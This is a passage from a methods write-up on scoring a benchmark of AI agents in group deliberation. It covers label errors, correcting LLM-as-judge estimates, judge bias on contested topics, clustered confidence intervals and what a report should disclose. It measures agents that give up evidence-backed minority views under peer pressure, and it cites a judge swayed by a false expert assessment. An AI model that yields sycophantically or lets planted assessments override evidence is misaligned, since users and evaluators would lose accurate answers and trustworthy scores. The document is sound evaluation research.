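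The effect of mislabeling depends on the mix of items. With 20 value minorities and 60 mistaken ones, the same 10% labeling error puts six mistaken minorities in the value group, so the responsive agent's value retention drops to 20/26, or 77%. A designer can limit this drop by keeping the two groups similar in size.

Labeling errors in the other direction are arguably worse. If annotators label four of the 40 value minorities as mistaken, the responsive agent's error correction falls to 30/34, or 88%. To score 100%, it would have to abandon four values that no evidence has refuted.

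To estimate $m$, the designer can ask a second group to label a random sample of the items without seeing the original labels. Where the two groups disagree, the designer should report the rates under both labels. The formula can't correct the score if people disagree about whether the claim is factual.

### Language models as judges

In most benchmarks, a language model reads the agents' messages and decides which claims each agent still holds. Its mistakes can create a difference between systems or hide one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for them with a standard formula from medical testing. Let $\hat p$ be the share of claims that the judge reports as still held, $a$ its sensitivity (the share of held claims that it recognizes) and $b$ its specificity (the share of dropped claims that it recognizes as dropped). The corrected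 share is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + b - 1}{a + b - 1}.$$

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 scores agents as keeping 60% of their minority values. The corrected figure is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.70 − 1), or 50%. Without the correction, the same judge would score the agent that always yields as keeping 30% of its values.

The designer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from messages that people have labeled. With a judge this accurate, Lee and colleagues calculate that it can take about 200 labeled examples to get a confidence interval narrower than 0.1, even with unlimited test data. The method also assumes that each message has a true label, which is reasonable for the question "Does this agent still think parents should decide?" but not for "Is this agent right about parents?"

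Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the correction becomes unstable when $a + b - 1$ is small. The correction can also mislead when a judge assesses one system's answers more accurately than another's. On a set of biology questions, one judge's value of $a + b - 1$ was 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5. In the same case study, using one calibration for both models produced a confident estimate that ranked them in the wrong order of accuracy. A deliberation benchmark could easily have this problem, since some agents concede a point plainly and others hedge. The designer should therefore estimate the judge's accuracy separately for each system.

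Contested subjects make the judge's task harder. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), GPT-4o correctly fact-checked 64.8% of claims worded as facts and 78.8% of claims worded as opinions, and four other models had a similar gap. *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025) found that models were better at confirming true claims than at recognizing false ones. Current models may do better than these older ones, but a judge with either weakness could overlook planted errors. Having the judge match each agent's claims to the answer key is safer than letting it decide what is true.

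A judge may also favor one side. *MillStone* (2025) found that models consistently took one side on 21 controversial issues, though different models sometimes took different sides. For example, Llama 3.1 8B strongly favored the US military's use of drone strikes, while Grok 3 mini strongly opposed it. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that judges sometimes prefer answers that match the majority's opinion, which is a danger when scoring minority views.

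Using several judges helps identify difficult cases. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), four judges assessed 300 conversations on contested topics. All four agreed on 70%, at least three agreed on 91%, and most disagreements involved answers on the border between neutral and slightly partisan.

But judges can agree and still share a bias. The three judges in *PoliticsBench* (2026) agreed closely, and scored a left-leaning response at 50.1 on average and a right-leaning one at −62.3. A response written to be balanced got 15.5, on the left-leaning side of zero. A designer can check for such a bias by reversing the sides of an item, so that the lone dissenter defends parental choice in one version and a requirement in the other. The judge should recognize both dissenters' claims equally often.

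Broad questions are another source of error. In a comparison by Pitre and colleagues, judges' scores matched human opinions about which of two debates was better only 56–63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Whether an agent still holds a particular claim is a narrower question and easier for people to check.

The judge also shouldn't see an item's label, the number of agents on each side or anyone else's assessment. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge with access to a database confirmed that all 200 rows had been moved correctly, but still marked the work as a failure after reading a false assessment that it took to be an expert's. Some further checks could also be used here. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which tests for bias about international conflicts, rescored every response with a judge from another model family, hid country names in a subset, and had two people rate 50 pairs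 of responses without seeing the judges' scores.

### Confidence intervals and the number of items

Scores from the same item aren't independent. Agents in one discussion read the same arguments, and repeated runs share the same wording and evidence. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for data of this kind. If $s_{ic}$ is score $i$ on item $c$, $\bar s$ is the average and $n$ is the total number of scores, the clustered standard error is approximately

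$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i (s_{ic}-\bar s)\Big)^2}.$$

The formula sums the deviations within each item before squaring them, so the standard error grows when scores on an item tend to be high or low together. Miller found that the clustered standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, was about three times the ordinary one.

Suppose a benchmark runs 40 value items five times each and measures value retention of 0.60. Treating the 200 results as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.67. If runs of the same item correlate at 0.5, the interval widens to 0.48 to 0.72. Even unlimited runs of each item would narrow it only to about 0.49 to 0.71, so money is usually better spent on adding items than on adding runs.

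Thirty items with mistaken minorities are enough to test artificial agents, which behave the same way every time, but too few for precise estimates about real systems. With one run per item, an error correction rate of 0.60 would have an interval from 0.42 to 0.78. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 0.10 takes about 90 items, and plus or minus 0.05 takes about 370.

Comparisons are more precise when the scorer uses the difference on each item. In the earlier example with 40 agents, assuming one agent per item, the interval for the 0.25 drop in value retention runs from about 0.08 to 0.42. For more complex designs, a scorer can use a clustered bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole items at random and recalculates the result. Hao and colleagues did this 20,000 times and got an interval of 27.5% to 31.2% for their strict conformity rate. Each draw should keep a planted item with its matched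 version, and should also keep together items that depend on the same disputed fact. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for clustered and paired calculations.

### What a benchmark report should disclose

Zhu and colleagues checked ten widely used agent benchmarks against a list of reporting standards, and none met all of them. For a deliberation benchmark, the report should include:

- the items, claim tables and dated answer key, with the annotators' level of agreement;
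- the number of value, correct and mistaken minorities;
- value retention, truth retention, error correction and the verdict score, each with its numerator, denominator and an interval clustered by item;
- the same results from the no-peer control, with the exact prompts;
- the scores of the artificial agents, including the one that never yields;
- the results on planted and matched items;
- the judge model, its instructions, and its sensitivity and specificity for each system;
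- the estimated rate of labeling errors and how much they could change the scores;
- the number of items and runs that the scorer left out, and the reasons.
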